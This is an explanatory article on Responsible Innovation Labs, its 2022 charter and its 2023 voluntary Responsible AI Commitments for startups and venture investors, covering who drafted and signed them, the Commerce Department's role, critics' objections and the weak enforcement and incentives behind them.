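# Responsible Innovation Labs and its voluntary AI commitments for startups

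## How Responsible Innovation Labs began, 2021 to early 2023

Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL) is a small US nonprofit that tries to get technology startups and their investors to think about the harm a product might do before it is released. It is best known for the Responsible AI Commitments, five voluntary promises about artificial intelligence that it published in November 2023 for startups and investment firms to sign. Its founders are Hemant Taneja, who runs the venture capital firm General Catalyst, and two former executives of the payments company Stripe, Jon Zieger and Diede van Lamoen. For its first two years, before it turned to AI, RIL dealt with technology companies of every kind. Its argument for working through investors dates from that period, as do some of its difficulties.

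### Why work through investors

A venture capital firm buys minority stakes in young companies, called its portfolio companies, usually long before they make a profit. Most of the money comes from limited partners, who are outside investors, such as university endowments, that put money into a fund for years and let the firm choose the companies. Many portfolio companies fail, so a fund depends on the few that grow enormously.

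A minority stake gives an investor some leverage over a startup, though not the power to give orders. Before investing, the firm carries out due diligence, checking the product, the accounts and the legal position. It can also ask anything else it likes, such as how the startup tests its AI model or where the training data came from, and a founder who needs the money will usually answer. Afterwards the firm often has a seat on the board, and the founder will probably have to raise money again within a couple of years. If several large firms asked the same questions about AI, they could reach many startups that are still too small for a regulator to notice.

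MozFest's *Venture Capital, Digital Rights, and the Future of Responsible Tech Investing* (2022), a panel at the Mozilla festival, pointed out that founders around the world copy the kinds of company that big US funds back. It also asked whether traditional venture capital is fundamentally at odds with healthier technology. That's a fair question, since a fund that depends on a few huge winners wants fast growth, and being careful takes time. Taneja argues that the conflict mostly goes away if a company builds responsibility into its business from the start.

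### The founders and their argument

Taneja started General Catalyst's Silicon Valley operations in 2011. In *Scaling responsibly, for your users and the world*, Gil lists Snap, Stripe, Gusto and Grammarly among Taneja's investments. Zieger spent almost a decade as a lawyer at Microsoft and then became Stripe's general counsel; van Lamoen ran Stripe's international business. The three knew one another through General Catalyst's early investment in Stripe.

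Before RIL existed, Taneja had written a *Harvard Business Review* article declaring that the era of "move fast and break things", Facebook's old motto, was over. He repeated the argument in a 2021 Stanford eCorner talk, *Focus on Mindset and Mechanisms*. In his view, the great majority of founders don't intend to harm anyone and most harms are side effects, so founders need the habit of working out the second- and third-order effects of what they sell and then watching for them.

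He turned this into a book, *Intended Consequences*, written with Kevin Maney and published in January 2022. Taneja (2022) argued that responsible innovation depends on mindset and mechanism. Mindset means that leaders keep asking what could go wrong once the product is in use, and mechanism means that the company has arrangements to make somebody act on the answer. He argued that good intentions achieve nothing without mechanisms, and that mechanisms are useless in a toxic culture. He also proposed a "minimum virtuous product" to replace the "minimum viable product" that startups commonly release, which is the roughest version that will show whether anyone wants the product.

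In O'Reilly's *Principles and Practices of Responsible Innovation*, an extract from the book *Intended Consequences*, Taneja also predicted that the most successful companies of the next couple of decades will be the ones that practise responsible innovation. He was blunter in *Fortune*'s *After Facebook and Twitter layoffs, dozens of companies* (Vanham, Meyer and Murray, 2022), saying that two companies from his own portfolio, Stripe and the healthcare company Transcarent, "don't have to choose between impact and return" and would "create maximal financial return". According to the publisher's description, the book also gives examples of profitable billion-dollar startups that work on inequality, climate change or chronic disease.

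These examples are weak evidence for a general rule. An investor picked them, some from companies he partly owns, and he picked winners. Testing the claim would require comparing companies that adopted these practices with similar companies that didn't, including the responsible ones that went bankrupt. Facebook, which Taneja and Zieger both use as a warning, is an awkward case for the claim because it made its shareholders very rich. Taneja can reasonably reply that he is talking about the next twenty years, but then nobody can check his prediction for a long time.

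In a conversation published as Stanford eCorner's *What is Responsible Innovation?* (2021), Zieger argued that a very young company can still change how it makes money, but that once it has promised investors certain results and built teams around them, the incentives drive the company. His argument doesn't depend on responsibility being profitable. As an example, he described a conference that the Associated Press held in 2008 or early 2009, where academics warned about filter bubbles, in which software shows people only the news that suits them. He said people from Google, Facebook and elsewhere thought this wasn't worth worrying about because most people got their news from newspapers and television. Zieger thinks somebody should have measured the problem and tracked it, though he granted that we'll never know whether that would have changed anything. *Speaker Series Recap* (Ryan, 2022)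 quotes him making the same point more generally the following spring: "If you are getting the wrong outcomes, you have the wrong incentives."

### When RIL began

RIL began in 2021. Some accounts give June 2022, when it announced its charter, or 2023, the year of the AI project, but both are too late. Zieger left Stripe at the beginning of 2020 and, after some time off, began discussing the idea with former colleagues. When Stanford published its conversation with him on 1 September 2021, RIL already had a team and a class of summer interns, and his host described it as being in its first year. The tax filings in *Responsible Innovation Labs Inc*, a page in ProPublica's database of nonprofits, also start with 2021, when RIL took in $614,060. The first filing names all three founders.

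Zieger said in that conversation that RIL had first meant to help early-stage companies, on the theory that earlier is better, but that this hadn't worked. General Catalyst introduced RIL to founders in its portfolio. Many of them cared about the subject, but they were short of customers, staff and cash, and they told him, in effect, that they didn't have much time for anything that wouldn't help them grow faster. Diversity in hiring was the exception, because it bore directly on building a team. AI ethics was one of the topics that got whatever time was left over. So RIL turned to somewhat older companies, from two or three years before a stock market listing to shortly after it, because they have a general counsel or a head of personnel whose job already includes such matters.

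It had also tried working through limited partners, hoping that endowments would press venture capital firms, which would then press startups. Zieger said only that this "turned out for a variety of reasons not to be super fruitful".

RIL's first project was on what Zieger called platform governance, the rules for who may use a product and when a company may remove them. He admitted that the choice was opportunistic. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Amazon's cloud business cut off the social network Parler, Twitter banned the president, and companies whose terms of service had covered the matter in a sentence or two at most suddenly wanted help. Zieger thought most companies would gladly accept clear, detailed regulation because it would spare them hard judgement calls. But he expected lawmakers to produce a vaguer, general duty of diligence that would add legal risk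 and settle little, so he thought the core of the work would have to come from industry. This was an argument for self-governance, in which an industry writes and applies its own rules without legal force, and RIL's AI project later took the same approach.

He said RIL would judge itself by how many companies used its frameworks to make decisions and, "maybe more importantly", by whether venture capital firms and other investors used its standards as criteria for investment. These tests are harder to pass than a count of signatures because they require companies and investors to put RIL's work into practice.

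### The charter of June 2022

On 13 June 2022 Responsible Innovation Labs (2022) announced that its advisory board had ratified a charter and that a first group of members had committed to it. The charter has five pillars, which are presumably the five values RIL named in its tax filing for 2022, reproduced on the data site Intellispect: shared prosperity, sustainability, respecting people, societal responsibility and championing inclusion. Four of these roughly match the pillars Zieger had described the year before (privacy and safety, diversity, economic opportunity, and the environment), while societal responsibility was new. Members also agreed to two general approaches, which the MacArthur Foundation's grant page, *Responsible Innovation Labs*, lists as innovating intentionally and operating with accountability and transparency.

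These principles are so broad that they exclude very little. RIL's announcement included no way to check whether members followed them. Working groups of members, one for each pillar, were to work out the details later.

General Catalyst published the full list of forty members, itself included. Venture capital firms were the largest group, among them Bessemer Venture Partners, Khosla Ventures, Lux Capital and Thrive Capital. The endowment managers of Oxford and Princeton also joined, so RIL had some limited partners as members, though Zieger had first thought of using limited partners as leverage. About a dozen members were operating companies, including Grammarly, Gusto, Samsara and Warby Parker.

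Taneja chaired the advisory board, which had fifteen members. Some were well-known executives from older companies, such as Sam Palmisano, formerly of IBM, and two came from the business schools at Harvard and Yale. Eight of the fifteen had a direct tie to one investment firm, General Catalyst. Taneja, Ken Chenault and Ken Frazier held posts there, and five others ran companies it had backed or helped to create: Cityblock, Guild Education, Gusto, Transcarent and Warby Parker. Many such groups start this way, since founders ask the people they know, and these ties help to explain how RIL signed up forty members so quickly. They also make the list poor evidence of how far the idea had spread beyond Taneja's own circle.

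RIL said the working groups would produce standards for responsible innovation, which it planned to publish in the fourth quarter of 2022, but these don't seem to have appeared. The dated list in RIL's *Resources* includes a report on carbon accounting tools from 30 September 2022 and a survey from 1 November, but no general standards then or later, and no framework for platform governance. In its filing for 2022, RIL described itself as "preparing to launch" standards for AI in the last quarter of 2023. These were the first standards it could point to, a year later than planned and limited to one technology.

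### Memos, a summit and a bank failure

RIL's publications in 2022 were mostly quick advice on events in the news. On 15 March, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it published an open letter to technology chief executives with questions for them to consider. On 29 June, days after the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, it issued a memo on what the change meant for companies.

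In October 2022, two days after the White House released its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL) published the memo closest to its later work. The Blueprint set out five nonbinding principles for automated systems, covering safety and effectiveness, discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and the chance to deal with a human instead. *RIL Guidance Memo* (2022) suggested that companies ask whether the Blueprint applied to them, what their own principles for AI were, and how they would put those into practice. For putting them into practice, RIL proposed an ethics review board, ideally with a majority of outsiders, which could start with three external experts and two employees. Much of the rest of the memo reprints the Blueprint's own examples, such as a model for predicting sepsis that hundreds of hospitals used and that performed worse than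 its designer had claimed.

The review board is more concrete than anything known from the charter, but it's a lot to ask of a startup with ten employees. The memo has no advice on how to test a model or what an investor should ask about one.

RIL's largest event of the period was the Responsible Innovation Founders Summit, held on 10 November 2022 in San Francisco, New York and online. It drew some attention because Meta had dissolved its responsible innovation team that summer and Twitter had fired its "ethical A.I." team the week before. Zvika Krieger, who used to run Meta's team, told Vanham and colleagues that such teams have to show more impact once money is tight. Taneja saw a deeper problem. He said companies like Meta had lacked the right governance and business model early on, so their efforts were only ever reactive. Krieger's explanation implies that companies keep up voluntary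 programmes in general only while they can afford to.

The agenda included a survey in which most technology executives, employees and informed citizens judged that the industry had so far failed to innovate responsibly. RIL presented the data as strengthening the case for shared frameworks. But an opinion survey can't show that a framework would change what companies do.

Accounts of the summit differ on small points. *Fortune* called it the first, while the law firm Morrison Foerster, one of whose lawyers spoke there, called it the second annual. This is probably because RIL's co-host, the Startups and Society Initiative, a group that made free tools for founders, had already held an event for the same audience, which it describes in *FutureProof Tech Summit*. RIL's 2022 filing says it engaged nearly 500 technology leaders, apparently referring to the summit, and the Startups and Society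 Initiative later put attendance at more than 700.

The Initiative gave that higher figure in a notice announcing that it had "formally joined forces" with RIL. The undated notice includes an invitation to a RIL summit in September 2025, so the merger almost certainly happened that year. The two had been partners in 2022.

RIL kept to a similar mix in early 2023. In January it held a webinar on moving into climate technology with Tom Steyer, whose firm Galvanize Climate Solutions was a charter member. In March Silicon Valley Bank, where a large share of US startups kept their cash, collapsed after a run on its deposits. Taneja organised an open letter, signed by 120 companies, that supported the bank provided another institution bought it (Confino, 2023, *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage “responsible” AI use*). He also worked with other venture capital firms on advice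 to help startups guard against future bank runs. Confino attributes these efforts to Taneja and doesn't mention RIL in connection with them. RIL itself played a smaller part. It held a webinar on the lessons of the collapse, listed under 28 March in Responsible Innovation Labs' *Events*, and in June it released a guide to managing a company's cash.

By that summer RIL was putting most of its effort into AI. Its short paper *Overview* announced a coalition to write a "Responsible AI Protocol" and argued that none of the many other AI initiatives paid enough attention to startups. The intended readers again included early-stage founders, who had told Zieger two years earlier that they didn't have the time.

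## What the 2023 Commitments ask, and who signed them

RIL began drafting its AI guidance in April 2023, the same month that Taneja's firm, General Catalyst, published *A Manifesto for Responsible AI*. The manifesto divided responsibility for AI among the people who train models, the companies that build on them, consumers, policymakers and investors. It said investors should use "their checkbooks and governance rights prudently". The firm said it already asked questions before every AI investment, such as whom the company's decisions might hurt and what could go wrong as the company grew. It also pointed out that a small startup can't necessarily comply with guidelines that Google or Facebook could manage, and called for tools that anyone could use.

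### Who wrote them, and when

*Responsible AI Coalition*, Responsible Innovation Labs' overview from that summer, lists a core working group of twenty people. They included Liane Lovitt from the AI developer Anthropic, Chloé Bakalar from Meta and Paula Goldman from Salesforce. Two members had held senior federal posts, Aneesh Chopra as the government's chief technology officer and Michelle Lee as head of the Commerce Department's patent office. Six worked for or advised General Catalyst or RIL, and two more ran Grammarly and Hive, which General Catalyst's manifesto lists among the companies the firm works with.

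Few members ran companies like the small startups they were writing for, and none came from a consumer or civil rights group, though RIL said its wider coalition included civil society. Navrina Singh of Credo AI and John Dickerson of Arthur had a commercial interest in the result. Their companies sell software for governing and monitoring AI models, and demand for it would rise if investors started asking startups how they do this. Both also knew the practical side of this work better than most people.

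The group's stated goals included moving fast and producing practical, specific guidance that drew on existing open-source tools. RIL also aimed to promote "constructive competition" and make room for evidence-based regulation, and it planned to publish recommendations for regulation alongside the Protocol. A person close to the project told Confino that it focused on startups to keep AI rules from favouring the biggest companies.

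The group met weekly through the summer. News of the draft came out in September, and Taneja described the plan at a *Fortune* conference on 3 October. RIL published the Commitments and the 15-page Protocol in San Francisco on 14 November.

By then the federal government had acted twice on AI safety, mainly with the largest developers in mind. On 21 July the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as Claypoole and Wu recount in *Tech Giants' Pledge*. The companies agreed to have insiders and outsiders test models for dangers such as helping with biological or cyber attacks. But commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models more powerful than GPT-4 and any other model then released, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). At the end of October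 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It directed the Commerce Department to ask frontier developers, those building the most capable models, to disclose their safety tests and security measures, according to remarks by the U.S. Department of Commerce.

So a startup that built a product on GPT-4 had made no promises in July and had nothing to disclose under that part of the order. RIL wrote its commitments for companies like this. But Taneja didn't want the government to fill the gap with strict rules. In his launch post on X, he described the order as mostly reporting requirements so far but warned that it could turn into regulation that slows innovation. The hosts of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution read the post out in *AI Discourse Deranged*, an episode recorded that week.

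### The five commitments

The newsletter Ben's Bites lists the five headings in *Responsible Innovation Lab*: secure organizational buy-in on responsible AI, foster trust through transparency, forecast AI risks and benefits, audit and test to ensure product safety, and make regular and ongoing improvements. The Protocol gives steps for a startup under each heading.

Investors promised less. Sherry, in *5 Steps Your Business Needs to Take to Build Responsible AI*, an article for the business magazine *Inc.*, reports that the venture firms committed to encourage their portfolio companies to adopt the Protocol and to consider it in due diligence. A firm can keep both promises and still invest in a company that ignores the Protocol. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, in *Venture Coalition Commitments Encourage Responsible AI Development in Absence of Regulatory Guidance*, expected signatories to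 go further and look for specific evidence from startups. The firm was also telling businesses to take legal advice, so it had some reason to make the change sound large, but its prediction is still a useful guide to what a conscientious investor might ask.

Organisational buy-in means that people across the company take part in decisions about AI. RIL suggests a recurring meeting, called a Responsible AI Key Stakeholder Forum, with someone from every part of the business. Gaurab Bansal, RIL's executive director, told Sherry that risk grows when departments don't talk to one another. The forum is much lighter than the ethics board with a majority of outsiders that RIL proposed in its October 2022 memo, and a startup could run one. An investor would ask who in the company oversees AI and whether the founders agree with the Commitments. None of the published accounts describes a power to stop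 a release, or explains what happens if the forum's members disagree with the chief executive.

For transparency, RIL suggests that a startup publish a statement of how it plans to use AI, what the risks are and what it is doing about them. It also suggests publishing a model card for each new model version the startup deploys, a short document stating what the model is for, how it was tested and where it fails. Lowenstein Sandler thought investors would make startups put more work into explaining their products. Taneja summarized this commitment as "appropriate transparency and documentation", and Nathan Labenz, a host of The Cognitive Revolution, remarked that readers have to work out for themselves what is appropriate. Working this out is harder for a company that rents its model from a large developer, because it can report its own tests but may know little about the data used to train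 the model.

A startup is supposed to forecast risks and benefits before it builds the product. In Sherry's account, the founders consider whether the model is reliable, secure and unbiased, what data it uses and whether it fits the company's values. The investor then asks to see the forecast. General Catalyst said it was already asking a similar question, about what might go wrong as a company grows, so the commitment may have changed little for that firm. Writing the risks down early takes little effort and is probably worthwhile. But the accounts include no method for weighing a benefit to one group against a harm to another, and no level of risk at which a startup should drop the idea.

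Auditing and testing would probably add the most work. Once a product exists, RIL wants the startup to test it regularly, watch for errors, keep people involved when AI informs a decision, and limit unintended uses. Lowenstein Sandler expected investors to look for detailed test plans and for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The large developers had promised in July to use outside testers as well as their own, but the Protocol, as described, lets a startup do all its own auditing. Labenz thought the right depth depends on the product. His company, Waymark, uses a language model to write video scripts, and the worst it could produce is hostile or racist text, so he saw no reason to hold it to the standard of a leading AI laboratory. That seems right, but it leaves each company to decide how dangerous its own product is.

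Under the last commitment, ongoing improvement, the startup repeats the earlier steps as the product changes by continuing to test, updating the forecast and telling the people affected what is different. Labenz considered this ordinary practice for anyone who makes software. It could matter more to investors than the other commitments, since a venture firm stays involved for years and can raise the subject at board meetings long after due diligence. But the promise to "encourage" portfolio companies sets no schedule for doing so.

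The Commitments sounded stricter in press reports before the launch. On 3 October Confino wrote that signatories would agree to disclose safety evaluations, submit to regular audits and carry out improvements. "Submit to" suggests that someone else would conduct the audits. In the November version, companies audit and test their own products, and safety evaluations are listed as something to include in a model card, which is only a suggestion.

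Confino's paraphrase was probably stronger than the draft, and RIL probably didn't weaken the text afterward. Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* (2023), published six days before Confino's article, already described firms and startups being asked to "audit and test for product safety" and to make "regular and ongoing improvements", which is almost the final wording.

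### An invented example

Suppose a startup with five employees makes a tool that summarises patients' notes for doctors. It tests the tool on the notes of 200 patients who each have a recorded allergy, and in 4 cases the summary leaves the allergy out. That's 2%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 5%. If the true rate is 2%, a clinic that uses the tool for 1,000 such patients will get about 20 summaries with the allergy missing.

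The stakeholder forum here is a meeting of the whole company, and the founders would be wise to invite a doctor or a pharmacist. Their forecast, made before they wrote any code, should have listed information missing from the summary as a risk, because a doctor who trusts the summary could prescribe penicillin to an allergic patient. They would weigh that risk against the time the tool saves.

The fourth commitment asks for this test. Following RIL's suggestions, the startup would then tell doctors to check the original record before prescribing and discourage anyone from using the summary alone to choose a drug. If it publishes a model card, the card should report the 4 failures in 200. To improve the product, it might copy the allergy list straight from the record instead of having the model summarise it. It would then rerun the test on new cases, and again whenever the underlying model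 changed.

The published descriptions of the Commitments and the Protocol include no maximum error rate and no rule about release, so they don't settle whether the startup may sell the tool before fixing the problem. Read literally, a promise to "ensure product safety" would forbid selling a product known to drop allergies. But it would also forbid most software, and Bansal doesn't seem to have meant it that way. He told Sherry that "there's no such thing as perfect" and spoke of a baseline of responsibility before release, but gave no number. The founders could wait for the fix or release the tool now with a warning, and in either case say that they had followed the five steps.

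An investor that had signed would be in much the same position. It should ask for the test results, and it could make its investment conditional on a fix, but it could also invest without one. A firm answer would have to come from elsewhere, such as the hospital that buys the tool or the law on medical products. The Commitments could still make it more likely that the founders run the test at all, and that someone outside the company asks to see the result.

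### Who signed

Thirty-five investors had signed at the launch, according to Axios' *Commerce boosts new effort on responsible AI for startups* (2023) and InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups* (2023), a reprinted Bloomberg report. The best-known venture firms were General Catalyst, Bain Capital Ventures, Felicis, Insight Partners, IVP, Lux Capital, Mayfield and Ribbit Capital. SoftBank Investment Advisers, Intel Capital (the chipmaker's investment arm) and the Ford Foundation (a charity) also signed. The AI companies included Arthur, Credo AI and Inflection.

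Other reports give different totals, mostly because they count different things. Taneja's launch post gave "35+" venture firms and "15+" companies, or about 50 organisations, the total Labenz used on his podcast. Government Technology's *Tech Leaders Release AI Safety Principles With Federal Backing*, a reprint from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, gives 35 "companies and investor groups", presumably the same 35 investors described more loosely. PYMNTS (2023) gives "over 40" venture firms in one paragraph and "over three-dozen" in the next, so its higher figure is not very reliable. The newsletter Sourcery, in *AI's threat to humanity?*, wrote that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman had signed along with 50 other investors. This looks like a misreading of the combined total for investors and companies. Hoffman had also co-founded Inflection, which may be why the newsletter named him.

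The number of signatories then roughly doubled. By 15 February 2024, according to Lowenstein Sandler, over 100 venture funds "and others in the technology industry" had signed. The firm didn't say how many were venture funds, which matters because any force the Commitments have comes from investors' money.

Axios reported on 27 September that dozens of firms were said to have signed already. RIL was still working on the framework and didn't publish the final text until seven weeks later, so these firms were endorsing the general idea or a draft of the framework.

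OpenAI and Anthropic probably didn't sign at the launch. RIL's summer overview said both had "endorsed this effort" and were contributing to the Protocol, and Anthropic's Lovitt was in the working group. But that endorsement shouldn't count as a signature. Neither company is among the signatories that Taneja or the press named, and RIL would have had good reason to mention them. Labenz, who went through Taneja's list that week, thought Inflection was probably the biggest company on it. Inflection is also the only one named of the seven developers that had made promises to the White House in July. Meta, Salesforce and Grammarly had people in the working group too, but are missing from the published names. An employee who helps write a document doesn't commit their employer to it, and Anthropic and OpenAI had already made more specific promises about their own most powerful models.

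### What the Commerce Department did

The Commerce Department gave RIL feedback on the draft, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appeared at the launch. A senior official told Axios in September that the feedback concerned the department's priorities. Bansal said RIL had spoken with Biden administration officials several times before the release.

Several reports overstated the department's role. Confino called the project a "joint effort" and wrote that the government would enter into a voluntary agreement with venture firms, though the same article includes the department's more modest description. Axios described a "partnership" on launch day, and Sherry wrote that RIL had partnered with the department to develop the Protocol. None of them reports that the department did anything a partner would normally do, such as signing the document, paying for the work or checking whether firms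 comply. Bloomberg wrote only that RIL had consulted the department. A month after the launch, Axios's *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* (2023) also used the accurate phrase "developed with U.S. Commerce Department feedback".

Raimondo publicly supported the Commitments. She was in San Francisco that week for a summit of Pacific countries. She spoke briefly to the press, took no questions and then joined a closed discussion with investors and founders. Raimondo, a former venture capitalist, presented the Commitments as an extension of those the White House had obtained in July. "We can't just have (those commitments) from the biggest AI companies," she said, according to Government Technology.

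The department and the investors may have wanted different things from the project. The official who spoke to Axios in September hoped that voluntary commitments could "serve as a bridge to regulation". Axios reported in the same article that the effort was partly meant to head off top-down regulation, which some venture capitalists feared would reduce their returns. A loosely worded text could suit both groups for a while, because it left open whether regulation should follow.

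Raimondo's appearance was useful to the signatories afterwards. Three weeks later, Teresa Carlson of General Catalyst submitted a statement to a Senate forum on AI and national security. In *General Catalyst Speaker Statement*, Carlson (2023) called the firm an inaugural signatory of commitments that she accurately described as "unveiled with the Secretary of Commerce", and asked the government to invest more in computing power.

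## Criticism and replies, late 2023

The first critics thought RIL had gone much too far. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the rival venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, reposted the announcement on X with the words "Absolutely not", Government Technology reported. The investor Balaji Srinivasan, whose post Labenz read out on The Cognitive Revolution, said it showed a "philosophy of capitulation" and promised to fight government control over computing power. According to PYMNTS, some people in AI cancelled meetings with venture capitalists, and the head of one crypto company called the signatories a "very helpful list to not accept money from". PYMNTS didn't count the cancelled meetings, so it's hard to know whether any signatory lost a deal.

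Some of the criticism was about Taneja himself. The Information later described a "loud chorus of jeers" from other venture capitalists at his idea that profit should come with purpose. Andreessen gave no argument in his two-word comment, but he had given some reasons in June. He compared AI guardrails to content moderation on social media, which he saw as governments and activists imposing their views on digital platforms (Fortune, 2023).

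### Regulatory capture

Critics feared that the voluntary pledge could lead to regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the rules to their own advantage. Erik Torenberg, Labenz's co-host, explained most fully how this could happen, calling the pledge "a Trojan horse or a wedge". In his account, respected investors first concede that AI startups need some special oversight. This gives credibility to a governing body, which later gains the legal power to decide who may innovate. Companies then need its approval, and those with lawyers and contacts in Washington get it most easily. Torenberg thought social media companies had taken the same course by being contrite and reasonable with opponents who were not.

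In July 2023, Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that licensing would force newcomers to ask permission before building a model as good as the best existing ones, and that whoever controlled the licensing board would control the technology.

The critics had some grounds for expecting regulation to follow. A Commerce Department official had already called such commitments a possible "bridge to regulation". The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) states that the large developers intended their promises to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. Responsible Innovation Labs had said its project would produce recommendations for "industry regulation". Even the signatories disagreed about this. In Venture Daily's *Top VC Firms Unite to Create Protocol*, published the day after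 the launch, Ganesh Bell of Insight Partners said "This is not regulation", while Shahin Farshchi of Lux Capital expected that "the output of the community will be regulation".

The claim that regulation would lead to capture is weaker. A law modelled on the Commitments would require meetings, forecasts and tests, which is much less restrictive than requiring a licence to build. RIL's supporters also said they had chosen startups so that the rules wouldn't favour the largest companies. Lauren Wagner, an adviser to RIL, told Confino that big companies had teams of specialists with PhDs for this work and early-stage companies didn't. That is a good reason to write a guide for startups, but it also means a compulsory version would burden them most.

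Labenz thought the backlash was more likely than the Commitments to bring heavy regulation. Surveys showed that the public wanted government action on AI, he said, and an industry that attacked its own members for publishing best practices would look as if it needed controlling. Torenberg agreed that self-regulation could avert clumsy rules. He said part of the objection was to Taneja as its spokesman, whom critics found "too European".

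Labenz also pointed out that the Commitments could affect other companies without any new law. As he understood it from a search on Perplexity, an AI search engine, US product liability law requires manufacturers to take the care that experts in making similar products would take. If courts came to see RIL's steps as that standard, an injured customer could use them against a startup that had never signed. Labenz suspected that this explained some of the hostility. Such lawsuits seem a more plausible danger to non-signatories than a licensing board, but they would mainly benefit injured customers, so they would hardly be regulatory capture.

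### Open source

Anyone can download an open-source model, run it and change it. Startups like such models because they don't have to rent one from a large developer. But the publisher can't see what people do with the model afterwards. If the law made publishers liable for every use, cautious publishers would keep their models on their own servers and sell limited access, which suits large companies. A safety rule could therefore end open models even if it didn't mention them.

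Howard thought this would also make the world more dangerous. A few people at a few companies would have the full models, and everyone else who wanted that power would try to steal one or spend about $100 million training their own. If models were open, far more experts could look for threats and build defences, as they already do in cybersecurity.

Nothing in the published accounts of the Commitments forbids open models, and RIL's working group included Jonathan Frankle of MosaicML, a company that published them. But RIL suggested that startups limit unintended uses of their models, and a company has little control over how a model is used once other people have downloaded it. The objection is therefore much stronger for startups that publish models than for those that build products on someone else's.

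### Howard's argument about safety

In his own post about the Commitments, Howard objected to the fourth one, "audit and test to ensure product safety". He wrote that it is "literally impossible to *ensure* safety of a general purpose model", and that trying would probably reduce safety.

He explains why in his July essay, where he compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen. Nobody can make a computer that can't be used to send a blackmail threat. Likewise, he argues, the only way to prevent misuse of a model is to stop people from using it directly and offer them a narrow service instead. He thinks this backfires because it leads to the concentration of power described above. In *Politicians can't change math*, Howard (2024) makes the simpler argument that nobody can guarantee a released model won't cause harm, because it can be changed.

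Howard is right about models, but the commitment is about products, a distinction he insists on. In the same essay he wrote that one can only try to secure the use of a model, and he favoured regulating high-risk applications. He also wanted safety checks and audits before anyone connected AI to certain sensitive infrastructure. The hypothetical tool for summarising patients' notes is a use of a model, and its makers can count the allergies its summaries leave out. Asking for that test is much closer to Howard's proposals than to the licensing he criticised.

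His objection does hold for a startup that publishes a general-purpose model as its product. He was also right to object to the word "ensure", which promises too much for almost any product. RIL could have left it out, as the wording Axios reported in September did. RIL's Jama Adams later described the step in terms a startup can meet, as auditing outputs and testing "to identify potential risks" (Adams, in *A better way to build*).

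### Taneja's reply

Taneja answered the critics on 15 November, the day after the launch. PYMNTS reported that he stressed the need to preserve open source and avoid bad regulation, "like some EU proposals". On regulatory capture, he promised to make sure government heard from founders at all stages, not only from companies with "massive resources and DC presence". He also distinguished internal governance from regulation.

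The distinction between internal governance and regulation is sound. A company chooses its own internal rules and can drop them, whereas the state sets regulations and punishes those who break them. The Commitments are clearly internal governance, and Srinivasan's talk of government control over computing power doesn't fit them. But Torenberg was worried about what would come next, and the distinction doesn't answer that worry, since Taneja offered in the same reply to bring more founders into the conversation with government.

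His position on open source was also harder to hold than he made it sound. He wanted to keep the best technology out of "the wrong anti-democratic hands" without overreacting, but people in undemocratic countries can download an open model as easily as anyone else, so he would eventually have to choose between those two aims.

At a later *Washington Post* event, reported by MeriTalk, Taneja said that collaboration with Washington would move regulation to "the application layer", meaning the products that companies build on top of models. This is close to what Howard wanted. Most AI startups build such products, so the rules would fall largely on the companies RIL had set out to help.

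### Who would enforce them?

Other observers had the opposite worry, that the Commitments would change very little. Government Technology described the terms as general, with "no clear enforcement mechanism", and the Bloomberg report in InvestmentNews said investors and startups would have to enforce the standards on themselves. None of the published accounts mentions an outside audit or any penalty for a firm that signs and does nothing. Axios added that venture capitalists don't usually control the companies they back, although several together may hold a majority. PYMNTS found many critics who doubted that investors were equipped to audit an AI model. An investor that wanted an audit could hire someone qualified to do it.

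A voluntary pledge can be firmer than the Responsible Innovation Labs commitments. Paladin Capital Group's *Investment Principles and Commitments on Trust, Safety, and Security*, another set of promises by investors, covers new investments that a signatory leads and allows the promises to be written into the investment contract or followed up by the board where appropriate. Business Law Today's *Draft Model Clauses for Responsible Investing* includes a code of conduct for the investor as well as obligations for the company. A startup can be sued for breaking a contract, but ignoring its investor's encouragement would at worst cause tension with its board.

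Bansal answered that founders and investors would watch each other, telling Bloomberg that founders would look to the signatories to make sure they were "following through on their VC commitments, and vice versa". This seems optimistic. A founder sees how an investor treats one company and knows little about how it treats the others. If the investor asks no questions about AI, a busy founder is more likely to be relieved than to complain, and the investor has no reason to publicise a lapse at a company it partly owns. The people the product might hurt have the best reason to complain, but they have no part in the arrangement.

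Bansal told Axios that the aim of the Commitments was a "mindset of responsibility" that would become part of how people build companies. He didn't present them as a system of enforcement.

### When trust pays

Bansal's better argument was commercial. He told Axios, "We do believe trust is going to actually lead to scale," and he thought building responsibility in at the start was more efficient. Wagner likewise told Confino that startups need customers and customers need to trust what they buy.

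This should work reasonably well when the buyer is a large organisation that would suffer from the product's mistakes. A hospital has staff who can read a test report, doesn't want its doctors prescribing penicillin to allergic patients, and can cancel the contract. Bansal told Sherry that big corporate customers would care about transparency, which is probably true. Publicity also helps if the failure is easy to see. Labenz's example was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which earlier that year had told a user to divorce his wife, publicly embarrassing the company. But Microsoft had released the chatbot despite having far more reputation to lose than an unknown startup.

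A startup's incentive to be careful is much weaker when the person harmed isn't the customer. Suppose an employer buys software that screens job applications and wrongly rejects people with career gaps. The applicants never find out, and the employer is pleased with the time it saves. Careful startups also get no reward if buyers can't tell them from careless ones.

A venture fund's financial incentives can also discourage safety testing. Venture funds typically hold 20 to 30 companies, and an early investor looks for ones that could return ten times its money, according to the British and Dutch development investors CDC and FMO (2020). Suppose a fund puts $1 million into a startup that has a 20% chance of returning $10 million and otherwise returns nothing. The stake is worth $2 million on average. If six months of testing lets a rival get ahead and cuts the chance to 15%, the stake is worth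 $1.5 million. On financial grounds alone, the fund should want the testing only if skipping it would hurt the startup's chances at least as much, through lost customers or lawsuits. Harm to anyone else doesn't enter the calculation, and the fund can't lose more than its $1 million.

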